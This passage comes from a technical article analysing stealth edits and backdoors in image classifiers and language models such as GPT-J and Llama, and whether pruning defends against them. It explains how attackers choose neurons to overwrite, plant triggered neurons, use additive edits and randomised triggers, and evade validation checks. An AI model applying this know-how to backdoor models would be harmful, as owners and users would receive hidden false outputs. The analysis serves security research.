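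In that case, $n$ in the formula counts the usable directions, which may be far fewer than the neurons in the layer. The argument for this step also guarantees reachability only on a sufficiently small sphere around the target, but the column for $\delta = 1$ requires a sphere as large as the region that contains the whole validation set. Near-certain success in 20 dimensions therefore depends on a condition that a particular network may not meet.

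Triggers at the full radius have another drawback for the attacker. They lie at the edge of the region known to contain the validation data, and an owner could refuse inputs whose activation vectors are unusually far out. Just beyond the edge, where $\gamma\lVert x'\rVert \ge 1$, a trigger always succeeds because no validation point has a large enough norm to reach the threshold.

Inaccuracy affects the guarantee in a less obvious way. Suppose the attacker aims for the random point $x$ and finds an input that lands at $x'$ nearby. They build the neuron around $x'$, so it responds to its trigger however poor the aim was. The difficulty is that the direction of $x'$ is no longer perfectly random, and the error might have moved it towards a validation point. The proof allows for the worst case by widening the cap to

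$$\arccos\big(\gamma(1-\alpha)\delta\big) + \arcsin\alpha.$$

If the total reaches 90 degrees, the theorem gives no guarantee in any dimension. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1/3$, this happens once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.23. Much smaller errors can still greatly weaken the guarantee. In 200 dimensions with 2,500 validation inputs, Tyukin and colleagues calculate a guarantee of 0.956 at $\alpha = 0.01$, but only 0.105 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and −17 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

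A trigger further out tolerates more error. The theorem requires $(1+\alpha)\delta \le 1$, so $\delta = 1$ works only with perfect accuracy, but an attacker with an error of 0.1 can use $\delta = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2,500 validation inputs, the formula gives 0.92 in 30 dimensions and no useful value in 20. An attacker with a moderate error therefore needs some more dimensions, but 30 is still a very narrow layer by current standards.

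Accuracy can also improve as the number of directions falls. In one set of experiments with $\delta = 1/3$, the errors ranged from 0.179 to 0.436 when the attacker used 109 to 128 directions, but were at most 0.117 with 32 to 39. The success rate fell with fewer directions but recovered when Tyukin and colleagues doubled $\delta$, as expected from the theory.

### A useless bound does not protect anyone

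A negative bound means only that the attack is not guaranteed to succeed. The attack may still work, so a negative bound does not show that the owner is safe.

Tyukin and colleagues give 20 examples in an appendix, all from networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the most accurate attack, with $\alpha = 0.179$ and 112 dimensions, each validation input has a probability of at most 0.156 of lying in the cap, by the theorem. With seven inputs, the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the edit goes undetected is already negative, and the validation set had 2,475. In 17 of the 20 attacks, $\alpha$ was above 0.23, so the theorem didn't apply. Yet all 20 added neurons were silent on the entire validation set.

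The gap is unsurprising given how the proof works. It treats every validation point as if it had the maximum length, although a shorter point can lie in the cap without activating the neuron. It assumes that the trigger's error is in the worst direction, and it adds up the caps of different inputs as if they never overlapped. It also requires a margin below the threshold, which a ReLU neuron doesn't need.

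All three theorems give lower limits on the attacker's chance of success. They show that many dimensions are enough for a stealth attack under certain conditions, but not that an attacker needs them. An owner who wanted mathematical support for narrow layers would need an upper limit on that chance.

### When thousands of validation inputs count as few

The third theorem covers an attacker who can move the latent point in only a few directions, say five out of 200. Such a trigger differs from its target in few respects and may be easier to disguise. Putting $n = 5$ into the first theorem gives useless bounds, below −700 for the settings that Tyukin and colleagues tried. They get a much better guarantee by adding an assumption about the validation data.

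They assume that the validation points are random draws from a ball of radius $R/2$, which also contains the target, and that the points don't cluster too much. Formally, the probability that a point falls in any smaller ball of radius $r$ is at most

$$C\left(\frac{2r}{R}\right)^n.$$

With $C = 1$, the points are spread evenly through the ball, and with $C = 100$ they may be up to a hundred times as concentrated.

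In high dimensions this assumption has a surprising consequence. Take 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation points and $C = 100$, and fix any direction in advance. The ball extends a distance of $R/2$ from its centre in that direction. The probability that even one of the points lies more than half that far along is at most

$$2{,}500 \times 100 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-8}.$$

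All the validation points lie close to the centre of the ball when measured along the trigger's direction. The attacker therefore mostly has to avoid one direction, from the target to the centre of the data, instead of 2,500 separate ones. The probability of hitting that direction doesn't depend on the number of validation inputs. Tyukin and colleagues call this "concentrational collapse", because a validation set that looks large under the first theorem behaves like a small one. To compensate, the owner would need a validation set that grows exponentially with the dimension.

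They calculated the guarantees for $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 1/3$, 2,500 validation inputs and $C = 100$ in a latent space of 200 dimensions:

| Trigger error $\alpha$ | First theorem, 200 directions | Third theorem, 200 directions | Third theorem, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | not applicable | 0.0004 | 0.326 |
| 0.20 | −703.2 | 0.148 | 0.444 |
| 0.10 | −17.0 | 0.886 | 0.565 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 | 0.624 |
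| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.669 |

An inaccurate attacker does better in five dimensions than in 200. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the proof applies only if the trigger points at least 103 degrees away from the centre of the data. In 200 dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to 90 degrees from the centre, so hardly any qualify. In five dimensions the angles vary more, and about a third qualify. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the required angle is only 84 degrees, which most directions in 200 dimensions satisfy. Restricting an attacker to a few directions in a wide layer is therefore a doubtful defence, at least if the data meet the assumption.

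The assumption is restrictive, though. If the points lie on a surface with fewer than $n$ dimensions, the probability of a small ball of radius $r$ around one of them shrinks more slowly than $r^n$, so no finite $C$ is large enough. This happens in a layer where most neurons output exactly zero for any given picture. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help an attacker against defences that enforce sparse activations in a wide layer, but exactly sparse data would violate the theorem's condition. The attacker could restrict the analysis to the active coordinates, but $n$ would then be smaller and the collapse weaker.

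Narrowing the whole layer does weaken this guarantee. With the table's settings but only 50 dimensions, the third theorem no longer applies at any level of accuracy. It applies again if the attacker moves the trigger to $\delta = 1/2$, so here too the owner's gain depends on whether the attacker can find a better trigger.

### Measuring the dimension of the data

The first theorem depends on the number of directions available to a random trigger, and the third assumes that the validation data fill the space. *Stealth edits to large language models* replaces both with a quantity that anyone can estimate from a sample of activation vectors.

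Draw two vectors $x$ and $y$ at random from the data. Imagine a neuron that points towards $y$ and has its threshold exactly there. It responds to $x$ as well if $\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge 0$, so it cannot separate the two. The rarer such pairs are, the higher the intrinsic dimension. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $t$, the definition is

$$n(\mathcal{D}, t) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge t\big).$$

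The constants make the formula give $d$ for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, which matches the ordinary dimension. For a disc, the probability at $t = 0$ is 1/8, so the formula gives $-1 + 3 = 2$. For real activation vectors, the result need not be a whole number.

In the language models that the paper studies, a normalisation step places the activation vectors on a sphere, up to some stretching and shifting, before they reach the attacked weights. After undoing the stretching and shifting, every vector has length 1. The attacker picks a trigger prompt, computes its vector $\tau$, and builds a neuron that responds to $x$ when

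$$\langle x, \tau\rangle \ge 1 - \theta.$$

This neuron is the same as the one for image networks, with $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1 - 2\theta$. Normalisation gives the trigger the length that favours the attacker, and because it gives every vector that same length, a check for unusually long vectors can't detect the trigger. The attacker also doesn't have to search for an input that matches a random point, since the neuron is built around an actual prompt. But the prompt's direction is not uniformly random, so the formula for the size of a cap no longer gives the probability of a false activation, and the intrinsic dimension is used instead.

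The theorem bounds the probability that a random test prompt activates the neuron:

$$P(\text{activation}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + n(\mathcal{D},\, 2\theta(\theta-2))\right)}.$$

The proof uses two independent prompts. If both activate the neuron, they lie in the same small cap, so they are close together and satisfy $\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge 2\theta(\theta - 2)$. The probability that both activate it is the square of the probability that a single prompt does. It cannot exceed the probability that a random pair is this close, which is $2^{-(1+n)}$ by definition. Taking the square root gives the bound.

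For layer 18 of GPT-J, a language model with 4,096 coordinates in each activation vector, the paper reports an intrinsic dimension of 16.7. The bound is then

$$2^{-17.7/2} \approx 0.0022,$$

or about one prompt in 460. The measured rates were lower still: none of the Wikipedia prompts activated the detectors, and the rate on other factual prompts was 0.0002.

A rate of 0.0022 would not guarantee that the edit goes undetected on a large validation set, because the bound allows an average of five or six activations over 2,500 random prompts. For the union bound to guarantee a 99% chance of no activations, the intrinsic dimension would have to be about 35. Each loss of two dimensions doubles the bound, so a drop from 16.7 to 10 raises it to 0.022. As with the theorems for image networks, a weaker guarantee doesn't mean that the neuron will respond to more prompts.

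In a companion theorem, the test prompt is fixed instead, and the attacker draws the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a sentence or putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence in front of it. The formula is the same, except that it uses the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers. An attacker who doesn't know the validation set can use this result by estimating the dimension for several kinds of random trigger and choosing the kind with the highest value. An owner who measures only ordinary prompts would not find that value.

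### Why fewer neurons need not mean fewer dimensions

Intrinsic dimension depends only on dot products between activation vectors. Deleting a neuron that outputs zero on all the data changes none of these products, so the intrinsic dimension doesn't change. Deleting one of two neurons that always give the same output may change the lengths of the vectors, but the remaining neuron still carries the same information.

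Deleting a neuron can raise the intrinsic dimension. Suppose three neurons produce points spread evenly over an ordinary sphere of radius 1, while a fourth always outputs 5. The large constant makes all the normalised vectors point in nearly the same direction. With $\theta = 0.005$, about 26% of random pairs are too close to separate, and the intrinsic dimension is 0.9. Deleting the fourth neuron reduces the share of pairs that are too close to 1%, so the dimension rises to 5.6. The bound on false activations falls from 0.51 to 0.10, which helps the attacker.

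This example is artificial, but *Stealth edits to large language models* uses the same effect deliberately. It adds a block for inserting edits, which subtracts the average activation vector before normalising. In the same layer of GPT-J, the intrinsic dimension was 16.7 with this block and 13.9 for the features used by an earlier editing method called GRACE, although the network's neurons were the same. An attacker who can insert a block can therefore choose a more favourable centre for the data, whatever the owner has measured.

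Pruning active neurons may well lower the intrinsic dimension, since it removes real differences between inputs, but it may also lower accuracy for the same reason. The result would also depend on the layer. In the three language models tested, the intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the network, where edits also worked best. A low intrinsic dimension in the early layers offers little protection if an attacker can edit the middle ones.

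### The same property makes honest edits possible

*Stealth edits to large language models* describes an editing method that a model's owner can also use to correct a wrong answer to a known prompt. The owner installs a neuron that recognises the prompt and produces the correct answer. Like an attacker, the owner wants this neuron to ignore every other prompt. The same kind of neuron and the same theorem apply to both uses, so the paper concludes that a model that is easier to edit is also more vulnerable to stealth attacks.

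Lower intrinsic dimension would therefore make a hidden edit more likely to show up in testing, but it would also make the owner's own corrections more likely to change unrelated answers. If the dimension fell to 8, the bound on false activations would be 0.044, so a correction to one answer could affect up to about 4% of other prompts. This drawback matters less to an owner who never edits a model this way. Retraining can also correct mistakes, although it costs more and can introduce new ones.

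The theorem shows that high intrinsic dimension is enough for a selective edit, which is weaker than the paper's claim that a single metric "provably determines" editability. It doesn't show that low intrinsic dimension prevents such an edit, since a particular trigger may lie far from all the other data even if most random pairs of points are close together. Attackers can look for such a trigger, whereas an owner who wants to correct a mistake has to work with the prompt that caused it. Lowering the intrinsic dimension could therefore hinder the owner more than the attacker.

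## Experiments that replace, add or alter a single neuron

The theorems don't predict how many neurons an attacker could overwrite, so researchers have to count them, as Tyukin and colleagues did in 2021 for two kinds of image classifier. The neuron an attacker would try first was usually replaceable even in layers of only ten neurons, though less often than in wide layers. An attacker can also add a neuron or alter one that the network is using, and removing idle neurons matters much less against these attacks.

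### How the attacker chooses a neuron

The attacker has never seen the validation set, so the 2021 method looks only at the weights. It gives neuron $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_j |w_{ji}|,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. This sum is the L1 norm of the neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron with the lowest score has rank 1, and Tyukin and colleagues always replaced that one.

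If the neuron outputs $a_i$ for some picture, removing it changes the total that neuron $j$ receives by $|w_{ji}|a_i$. Over the whole next layer, these changes add up to $s_i a_i$, where $s_i$ is the neuron's score. In both of the networks that Tyukin and colleagues attacked, the next layer produces the class scores, so removing the neuron cannot change the answer for any picture whose top class leads by more than $s_i a_i$. For example, if a neuron has a score of 0.8 and outputs 3, removing it can reduce a lead by at most 2.4, so a picture with a lead of 5 keeps its class.

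Structured magnitude pruning can use exactly the same ranking as the attacker, ordering neurons by the size of their outgoing weights, smallest first. The owner then removes the neurons the attacker would target first, which is why Tyukin and colleagues suggest the ranking as a defence. If the owner deletes the first 20 neurons, the attacker starts with the 21st. The remaining neurons keep their order as long as the next layer keeps all its neurons, although retraining can change it.

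The ranking can mislead both the owner and the attacker. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output, but it makes the neuron's score ten times lower. An owner could make the ranking useless without deleting anything by rescaling the neurons to have equal scores. That would stop only an attacker who looks solely at outgoing weights, because anyone with some suitable pictures can measure how active each neuron is. The owner can do better than either ranking by outgoing weights or measuring activity by deleting each neuron in turn and checking the network's answers on the validation set.

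### Most neurons in one layer were replaceable

Tyukin and colleagues ran this check on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 87.56% of the test pictures correctly. They removed the 128 neurons of its last hidden layer one at a time and compared its answers on 1,000 validation pictures with those of the intact network.

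Individually removing 85 of the 128 neurons did not change the network's performance on these pictures. An attacker who ignored the ranking and picked a neuron at random would have had a 66% chance of finding a replaceable one.

Removing any one of the other 43 neurons changed fewer than 3% of the answers, and in most cases fewer than 1%. The number of replaceable neurons therefore rises from 85 when no mismatches are allowed to all 128 when the margin is 3%. An owner who compares every answer with a stored one would notice a single mismatch, but one who watches only the overall accuracy could easily miss ten changed answers in 1,000, especially if some of them changed from wrong to right.

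The figure of 85 may also be too high for other validation sets. The 1,000 pictures came from the training set, and networks are usually more confident about pictures they have trained on. The top class therefore leads by more, and fewer removals change it. Adding pictures can lower the count but not raise it, because each one is another chance for a mismatch. The comparison also appears to use only the chosen class, not the exact scores. If so, many of the 85 neurons may have affected the scores, but not enough to change the class.

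The owner can't necessarily delete all 85 together. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 for some picture, and three neurons each add 2 to that lead. Removing one of them leaves a lead of 3 and removing two leaves a lead of 1, but removing all three makes the network choose a different class. Each of the three is replaceable in the original network, but the owner can delete only two. After that, the third is no longer replaceable, because removing it would change the answer.

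This is the best case for pruning as a defence. Each deletion makes the network depend more on the neurons that remain, and an owner who kept deleting might reach a point where every remaining neuron matters for at least one validation picture. But the network's answer for that picture would then have a smaller lead over the alternatives, so a slight disturbance of any kind would be more likely to change it. Tyukin and colleagues removed only one neuron at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how many deletions this would take, or whether the network would still be accurate enough to use.

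### Layers of ten to 400 neurons

They compared layers of five widths, from 400 neurons down to ten, using 10,000 pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 7,500 pictures and kept 2,500 for testing. For each width, they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights, then recorded how often they could remove a neuron of a given rank without changing the output on the validation set.

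In networks with 400 neurons, removing the top-ranked neurons had no effect in over 90% of cases. In networks with only ten neurons, it still had no effect in over 60%. If mismatches were allowed on up to 0.3% of the validation pictures (about seven), an attacker could potentially succeed in every network with 100 or 400 neurons.

These results are discouraging for an owner. A layer of ten neurons is 97.5% smaller than a layer of 400, yet the attacker's first choice was still replaceable more than half the time. The smaller layer must have far fewer replaceable neurons, since it has only ten neurons in total, but an attacker needs only one.

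However, pruned layers should have fewer replaceable neurons than the narrow layers in the experiment, which were trained from scratch, provided the owner chooses well which neurons to keep. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data receives no correction during training, so it can stay inactive for good. A network that starts with ten neurons may therefore end up with fewer than ten that work, whereas an owner who trains 400 and prunes them to ten can keep ten that work. Ranking neurons by weight size could still keep an inactive one with large weights. The experiment also left the number of inputs at 200.

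Narrow layers had one clear advantage for the owner, because the worst damage was easier to notice. When removing a neuron changed the output, the worst losses of accuracy were much larger than in wide layers. But an attacker who first tested the edit on a few pictures of their own would notice the damage too, and could discard that neuron and try the next. Handwritten digits are easy to find for such a test, while private medical images would be harder to get.

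### How often the planted edits worked

Besides counting removals, Tyukin and colleagues planted attack neurons in both kinds of network, first as additions and then as replacements for the rank 1 neuron. For each attack on MNIST, they started from a target picture and adjusted its pixels until its latent point was close to the intended trigger point. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts, and $\delta$ is the distance from the target to the intended trigger point, as a fraction of the radius that contains the validation data.

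| Network | Directions available to the attacker | $\delta$ | Neuron added | Neuron replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 109–128 | 1/3 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST | 32–39 | 1/3 | 10 | 8 |
| MNIST | 30–39 | 2/3 | 20 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 9 on average | 1/2 | 13 | no count given |

On MNIST with the full set of directions, every added neuron worked, so the three replacements that failed probably did so more because of the loss of the original neuron than because of the new one. The gap was the same at $\delta = 2/3$, where adding a neuron succeeded 20 times and replacing one succeeded 17 times. If this explanation is right, the rank 1 neuron was replaceable in about 85% of these networks, whose attacked layer had 100 neurons. That rate falls between those for layers of 400 and ten neurons, but with only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

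For the two rows with fewer directions, Tyukin and colleagues made 5,000 noisy copies of the target picture and found the directions in which its latent point varied most. They kept 30% of these directions and searched for a trigger only within them. Half of the added neurons and 12 of the 20 replacements then failed, but doubling $\delta$ made up for the lost directions.

The restriction applied only to the attacker, so this experiment did not test a low-dimensional latent space. The network still had 200 neurons before the attacked layer, and the validation pictures were spread over the same latent space. If an owner had trained the network to use fewer dimensions, the validation points would have moved, and the attack might have become harder or easier.

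CIFAR-10 comes closer to a real test, because few of the attacked layer's inputs are active for any one picture. The attacker searched for triggers using only the neurons that were active for the target picture. Seven of the 20 added neurons failed because they responded to at least one validation picture. The attack didn't remove any neurons, so losing one can't explain these failures. They suggest that a low effective dimension makes it harder to edit the network undetected.

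Even so, 13 successes are more than the theory guarantees. In nine dimensions, the cap in the first theorem covers about a tenth of the sphere, so the bound would allow an attack neuron to respond to many of the 1,000 validation pictures. The comparison with MNIST is also hard to interpret, because the networks, pictures and validation sets were different, and Tyukin and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 attacks harder by dimming the target pictures to 70% of their brightness. The dimension was low because neurons were silent for most pictures, not because the layer was narrow, so pruning wouldn't necessarily reproduce it. Different pictures can activate different sets of nine neurons, and the owner may need all of them.

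They also gave the 20 MNIST triggers to the networks without the planted neuron. In 14 cases the intact network put the trigger in the same class as its target picture, so the false answer came from the planted neuron and not from a picture the network would have misclassified anyway. An owner who ran a trusted copy alongside the working model would see the two disagree only when the trigger arrived.

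### Replacing a neuron in a language model

*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) replaced the neuron whose incoming weights had the smallest L1 norm, whereas the 2021 attack had ranked neurons by their outgoing weights. The paper calls its selection rule a simple pruning strategy and notes that a better one could take its place. Research on pruning can therefore help attackers too, since they can use any improved method for finding expendable neurons to choose which one to overwrite.

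The experiments covered Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture from the other two. For each model, the researchers took 1,000 factual prompts from each of two collections and made one edit at a time, in layers at different depths. The new neuron's incoming weights made it activate on the prompt, and its outgoing weights steered the model towards a chosen answer. An edit counted as a success if the model's reply began with the right token (a word or part of a word) and contained the whole answer.

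They also tested attacks with randomised triggers. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service chatbot promises a free car in reply to a misspelt request but answers the correctly spelt request as before.

In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collections activated the new neurons. A wider test on GPT-J, with 1,000 edits and 8,640 texts from a general collection, produced no false activations. Llama also had none on 9,710 texts, and in Mamba false activations averaged about 0.016%. Early layers were less suitable because it was harder to find outgoing weights that produced the chosen answer, and in Mamba the edit itself seemed to disturb the model.

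Losing the old neuron was the main source of extra perplexity in later layers. To see whether this loss mattered in ordinary use, the researchers compared five versions of GPT-J: the original, one with the least-norm neuron in layer 18 set to zero, and three with that neuron replaced by an edit. All five had a perplexity of 18.5724 per word on the general collection of texts. On a short test of science questions, the original scored 48.90% and the other four scored 48.44%. On a harder test of general knowledge, the original scored 12.56% and the others 12.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores on three more tests didn't change.

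The model with the zeroed neuron matched the edited models every time, so even the small change in the science score came from removing the original neuron. An owner who relied on such benchmarks would have no reason to suspect an edit. Comparing the model's exact output probabilities would be more sensitive, because a neuron in GPT-J seldom outputs exactly zero and removing it should shift most probabilities slightly. It is unclear whether the owner could tell these shifts from rounding differences between machines.

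These results don't include a count comparable to the 85 of 128. The experiment tested one neuron per layer, always the same one, because the ranking depends only on the model's weights. The owner can identify this neuron and delete it, but the attacker will then use the next on the list. The makers of the compressed Polish model deleted 3,072 neurons from each feed-forward layer they kept. If an owner deleted that many using the attacker's ranking, the attacker would have to start with the 3,073rd neuron. Losing that neuron might disturb the model much more than losing the first, or hardly at all, and the experiment with the lowest-ranked neuron doesn't show which.

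A neuron with small incoming weights may still matter, because its outgoing weights may be large. There is some evidence of this from vision models. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also replaced the neuron with the smallest incoming weights. In Swin-b, an image classifier built from transformer blocks like those of language models, accuracy fell by an average of 0.55% over 40 edits and four layers. Layer averages ranged from a 1.4% drop to a 0.2% gain. Losing the old neuron is a likely cause of the overall drop, because the new neurons hardly respond to ordinary pictures, but the researchers didn't measure its effect separately. A careful owner could notice a drop of 1.4%.

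### Adding neurons instead of replacing them

An attacker who can add neurons to a network doesn't need to find one that can be replaced. In the MNIST experiments, adding a neuron succeeded 20 times, compared with 17 for replacing one. *Stealth edits to large language models* describes adding an extra block to the model, with one neuron for each edit. The researchers put 10,000 edits into such a block at once.

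With all 10,000 edits in place, 99.83% worked in Llama and all worked in GPT-J and Mamba. The researchers included only edits that had worked individually, so these rates measure how well the edits coexist. Perplexity on other factual prompts rose by 0.12% in Llama and 0.07% in GPT-J, and did not change measurably in Mamba. These edits keep all of the model's original neurons, which removes the main source of disturbance in the single replacements.

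Pruning beforehand does not prevent this. Checking the network's shape is the better defence, because it reveals even one extra neuron if the owner knows what the shape should be. Someone who downloads a modified model from a public repository may not know the correct shape. Many published models are altered versions of other models, and an unfamiliar block might be mistaken for a legitimate improvement.

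### Altering a neuron that the network is using

An attacker can also edit a network without changing its shape or what its neurons already do. Sutton and colleagues, who include two researchers from the 2021 study, developed such an edit for owners who want to protect their models from theft. It can add a "stain", a hidden response that identifies a stolen copy, or a "lock", which makes the model useless unless each picture contains a secret patch. Both use the equivalent of an attack neuron, which responds strongly to a trigger and hardly at all to anything else.

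Their simpler method replaces a neuron. The more interesting one for an attacker facing a pruned network is the "additive" stain, which adds the new response to a neuron that already has a job. Let $w$ be the neuron's incoming weights and $\beta$ its bias. The editor draws a random direction $v$ of length 1 and searches for a trigger whose activation vector $\phi^*$ has a large dot product with it. The new weights are

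$$u = w + cv, \qquad c = \frac{\Delta - \beta - \langle w, \phi^*\rangle}{\langle v, \phi^*\rangle}.$$

This makes the neuron's total for the trigger exactly $\Delta$. For any other input with activation vector $\phi$, the total changes by $c\langle v, \phi\rangle$, which is small if $\phi$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$.

Suppose the neuron's total for the trigger was 2 and the editor wants 50. If the dot product of $v$ and $\phi^*$ is 16, then $c = 48/16 = 3$. For an ordinary input whose dot product with $v$ is 0.25, the edit changes the neuron's total by only 0.75, so the neuron responds much as before. There is no idle neuron for the owner to find, and deleting the edited neuron would also remove its original function.

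The edit disturbs the neuron's response to ordinary examples less when the neuron has more inputs. For a random direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions, the square of $\langle v, \phi\rangle$ is on average $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/d$. The disturbance is smallest when the trigger points exactly along $v$. If such a trigger is as long as an ordinary activation vector, raising the neuron's total by 48 for the trigger changes its total for ordinary examples by about $48/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.75 for 4,096 inputs, 3.4 for 200 and 15 for ten. Real triggers are seldom so well aligned, which makes the disturbance larger.

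This gives some support for lower-dimensional layers, but the effect is gradual. Deleting half of 4,096 inputs raises the typical disturbance from 0.75 to 1.06. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small patch of every channel, so it has more inputs than the number of channels suggests. With three-by-three-pixel patches and 256 channels, it has 2,304 inputs.

An additive edit has a drawback for an attacker because it changes a working neuron's total for nearly every input, whereas a replaced ReLU neuron can output zero on the entire validation set. The additive edit will therefore usually fail a test that allows no change in the output scores, though it may well pass one that compares only the predicted classes. Pruning could make even the second test harder to pass if it has reduced the top class's lead over the runner-up on some validation images.

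The attacker also has less control over the result, because the neuron's outgoing weights have to stay roughly as they are to preserve its normal function. If they are 0.5 for "speed limit" and −0.1 for "stop", a response of 50 adds 25 to the "speed limit" score and subtracts 5 from the "stop" score, which may be what the attacker wants. With other weights, the same response could favour the wrong class. Sutton and colleagues use additive edits to leave an identifying pattern in a layer's activations. When they want the trigger to produce a particular class, they start from a replaced neuron, whose outgoing weights they can set freely.

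There is also less evidence for additive edits. Sutton and colleagues tested stains in two image classifiers and two object detectors, using 40 or 50 random directions per layer, but they replaced neurons rather than adding to them. No ordinary picture produced a stronger response than the trigger. Additive edits use the same kind of random directions, so the results support the claim that ordinary inputs produce weak responses along them. The tests didn't measure how much accuracy a network loses when a neuron it already uses is also made to respond to a trigger.

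### Pruning a network that already contains an edit

Sutton and colleagues tested pruning because a thief might use it to remove a stain. They pruned stained and locked networks by weight size, both with and without removing neurons, then measured how the hidden neuron's response to its trigger changed. They report that the stains and locks survived and that pruning had a "relatively small impact" on the response.

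A planted neuron can survive magnitude pruning because this method deletes small weights, and the neuron's weights need not be small. Their size grows with the response that the editor wants, so a neuron that had the smallest weights in its layer before the edit can have some of the largest afterwards. If pruning instead ranked neurons by their activity on ordinary inputs, a planted neuron that is silent on all of them would be among the first removed, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledge for stains that replace a neuron. A neuron with an added stain would survive this ranking too, provided its original function keeps it active.

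Pruning the planted neuron makes things worse when the neuron is part of a lock. A lock also includes a second change, which spoils the network's output unless the neuron responds to the secret patch, so deleting the neuron leaves the output permanently spoiled. Deleting the second change doesn't help either, because that change overwrote some of the network's original biases, which can't be recovered without knowing how strongly the neuron responds to the patch. A malicious insider could use a lock to make a model unusable for its owner, who would then need a clean copy.

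These tests pruned the network after the edit, but the 2021 recommendation is to prune first, and none of the three papers tests that order. The order matters most for replacement, because pruning first might leave no neuron that an attacker can overwrite unnoticed. For an additive edit, pruning first would mainly reduce the number of inputs and the size of the leads. The attacker could still choose any remaining neuron, and the more of these neurons the network needs, the harder it would be for an owner to delete the altered one without damaging the network.

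## Experiments that prune backdoored networks

Most security research on pruning concerns backdoors that a network has already learned. Pruning idle neurons removes some simple backdoors but fails against many newer ones and against attackers who expect it.

### The spare-capacity hypothesis

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor and still do its proper task well. Gu and colleagues had already found that triggers activate neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in face and speech recognition networks. They concluded that a defender might disable a backdoor by deleting the idle neurons.

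Manoj and Blum (2021) precisely define spare capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider a problem with two classes and a fixed family of classifiers, such as all the weight settings of one architecture. The family contains a classifier $h^*$ that is always right, and training picks a member that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The attacker adds training examples with a false label and a trigger, which must not change an input's true class.

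The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate sets of inputs, $X_1$ to $X_k$, that the family can label at will without disturbing its normal behaviour. For every choice of labels $b_1$ to $b_k$, the family must contain a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big) = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that if the family can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs in this way, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it can memorize none, no attack can meet their conditions. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so in a large training set they can be a tiny fraction.

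In a simple case, a linear classifier has three inputs, and the third is zero for all ordinary data. The first input lies between −5 and 5, and its sign gives the correct class. The trigger sets the third input to 10. A classifier with weights (1, 0, 1) classifies every ordinary example correctly but puts every triggered example in the positive class. The third input corresponds to an idle neuron, and deleting it makes triggered examples indistinguishable from ordinary ones. In general, if the data occupy only $s$ of a linear classifier's $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$.

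Another of their examples has spare capacity but no idle part to delete. The input is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The correct classifier switches class $s$ times along this interval, and the family of classifiers allows up to $d$ switches. Each pair of spare switches lets a classifier change class at one point and change back, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. With ten switches allowed and four needed, an attacker could plant three false answers, even though ordinary data fill the whole interval.

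The theorems therefore support the claim that backdoors need spare capacity, but not that they occupy idle neurons. The impossibility result rules out only attacks that leave ordinary behaviour perfectly intact, whereas real attackers accept a small loss of accuracy. Both theorems concern what a family of classifiers can learn, not what happens to a backdoor when someone prunes a network that has already learned it.

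### Deleting the least active neurons

Liu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and receives one with a backdoor. They reproduced three published attacks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a recogniser of spoken digits gave the next digit up when the audio contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a sticky note on them.

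The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activation. They then delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a chosen minimum. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer.

When Liu and colleagues deleted neurons from one layer of each of three backdoored networks, the first deletions had no effect because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Attack success fell sharply once they had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network, while accuracy was still close to its original level. Because a real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't measure attack success, the stopping rule uses accuracy. When the researchers stopped after a 4% loss of accuracy, attack success had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech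 and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

In these three networks, an owner could remove roughly 70% to 80% of a layer's neurons at once with little loss of accuracy. The counts of Tyukin and colleagues didn't show how many neurons could be removed together. Little loss of accuracy is a looser test than unchanged answers on every validation input, but the result suggests that wide layers can contain many neurons an owner could do without.

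### An attacker who expects pruning

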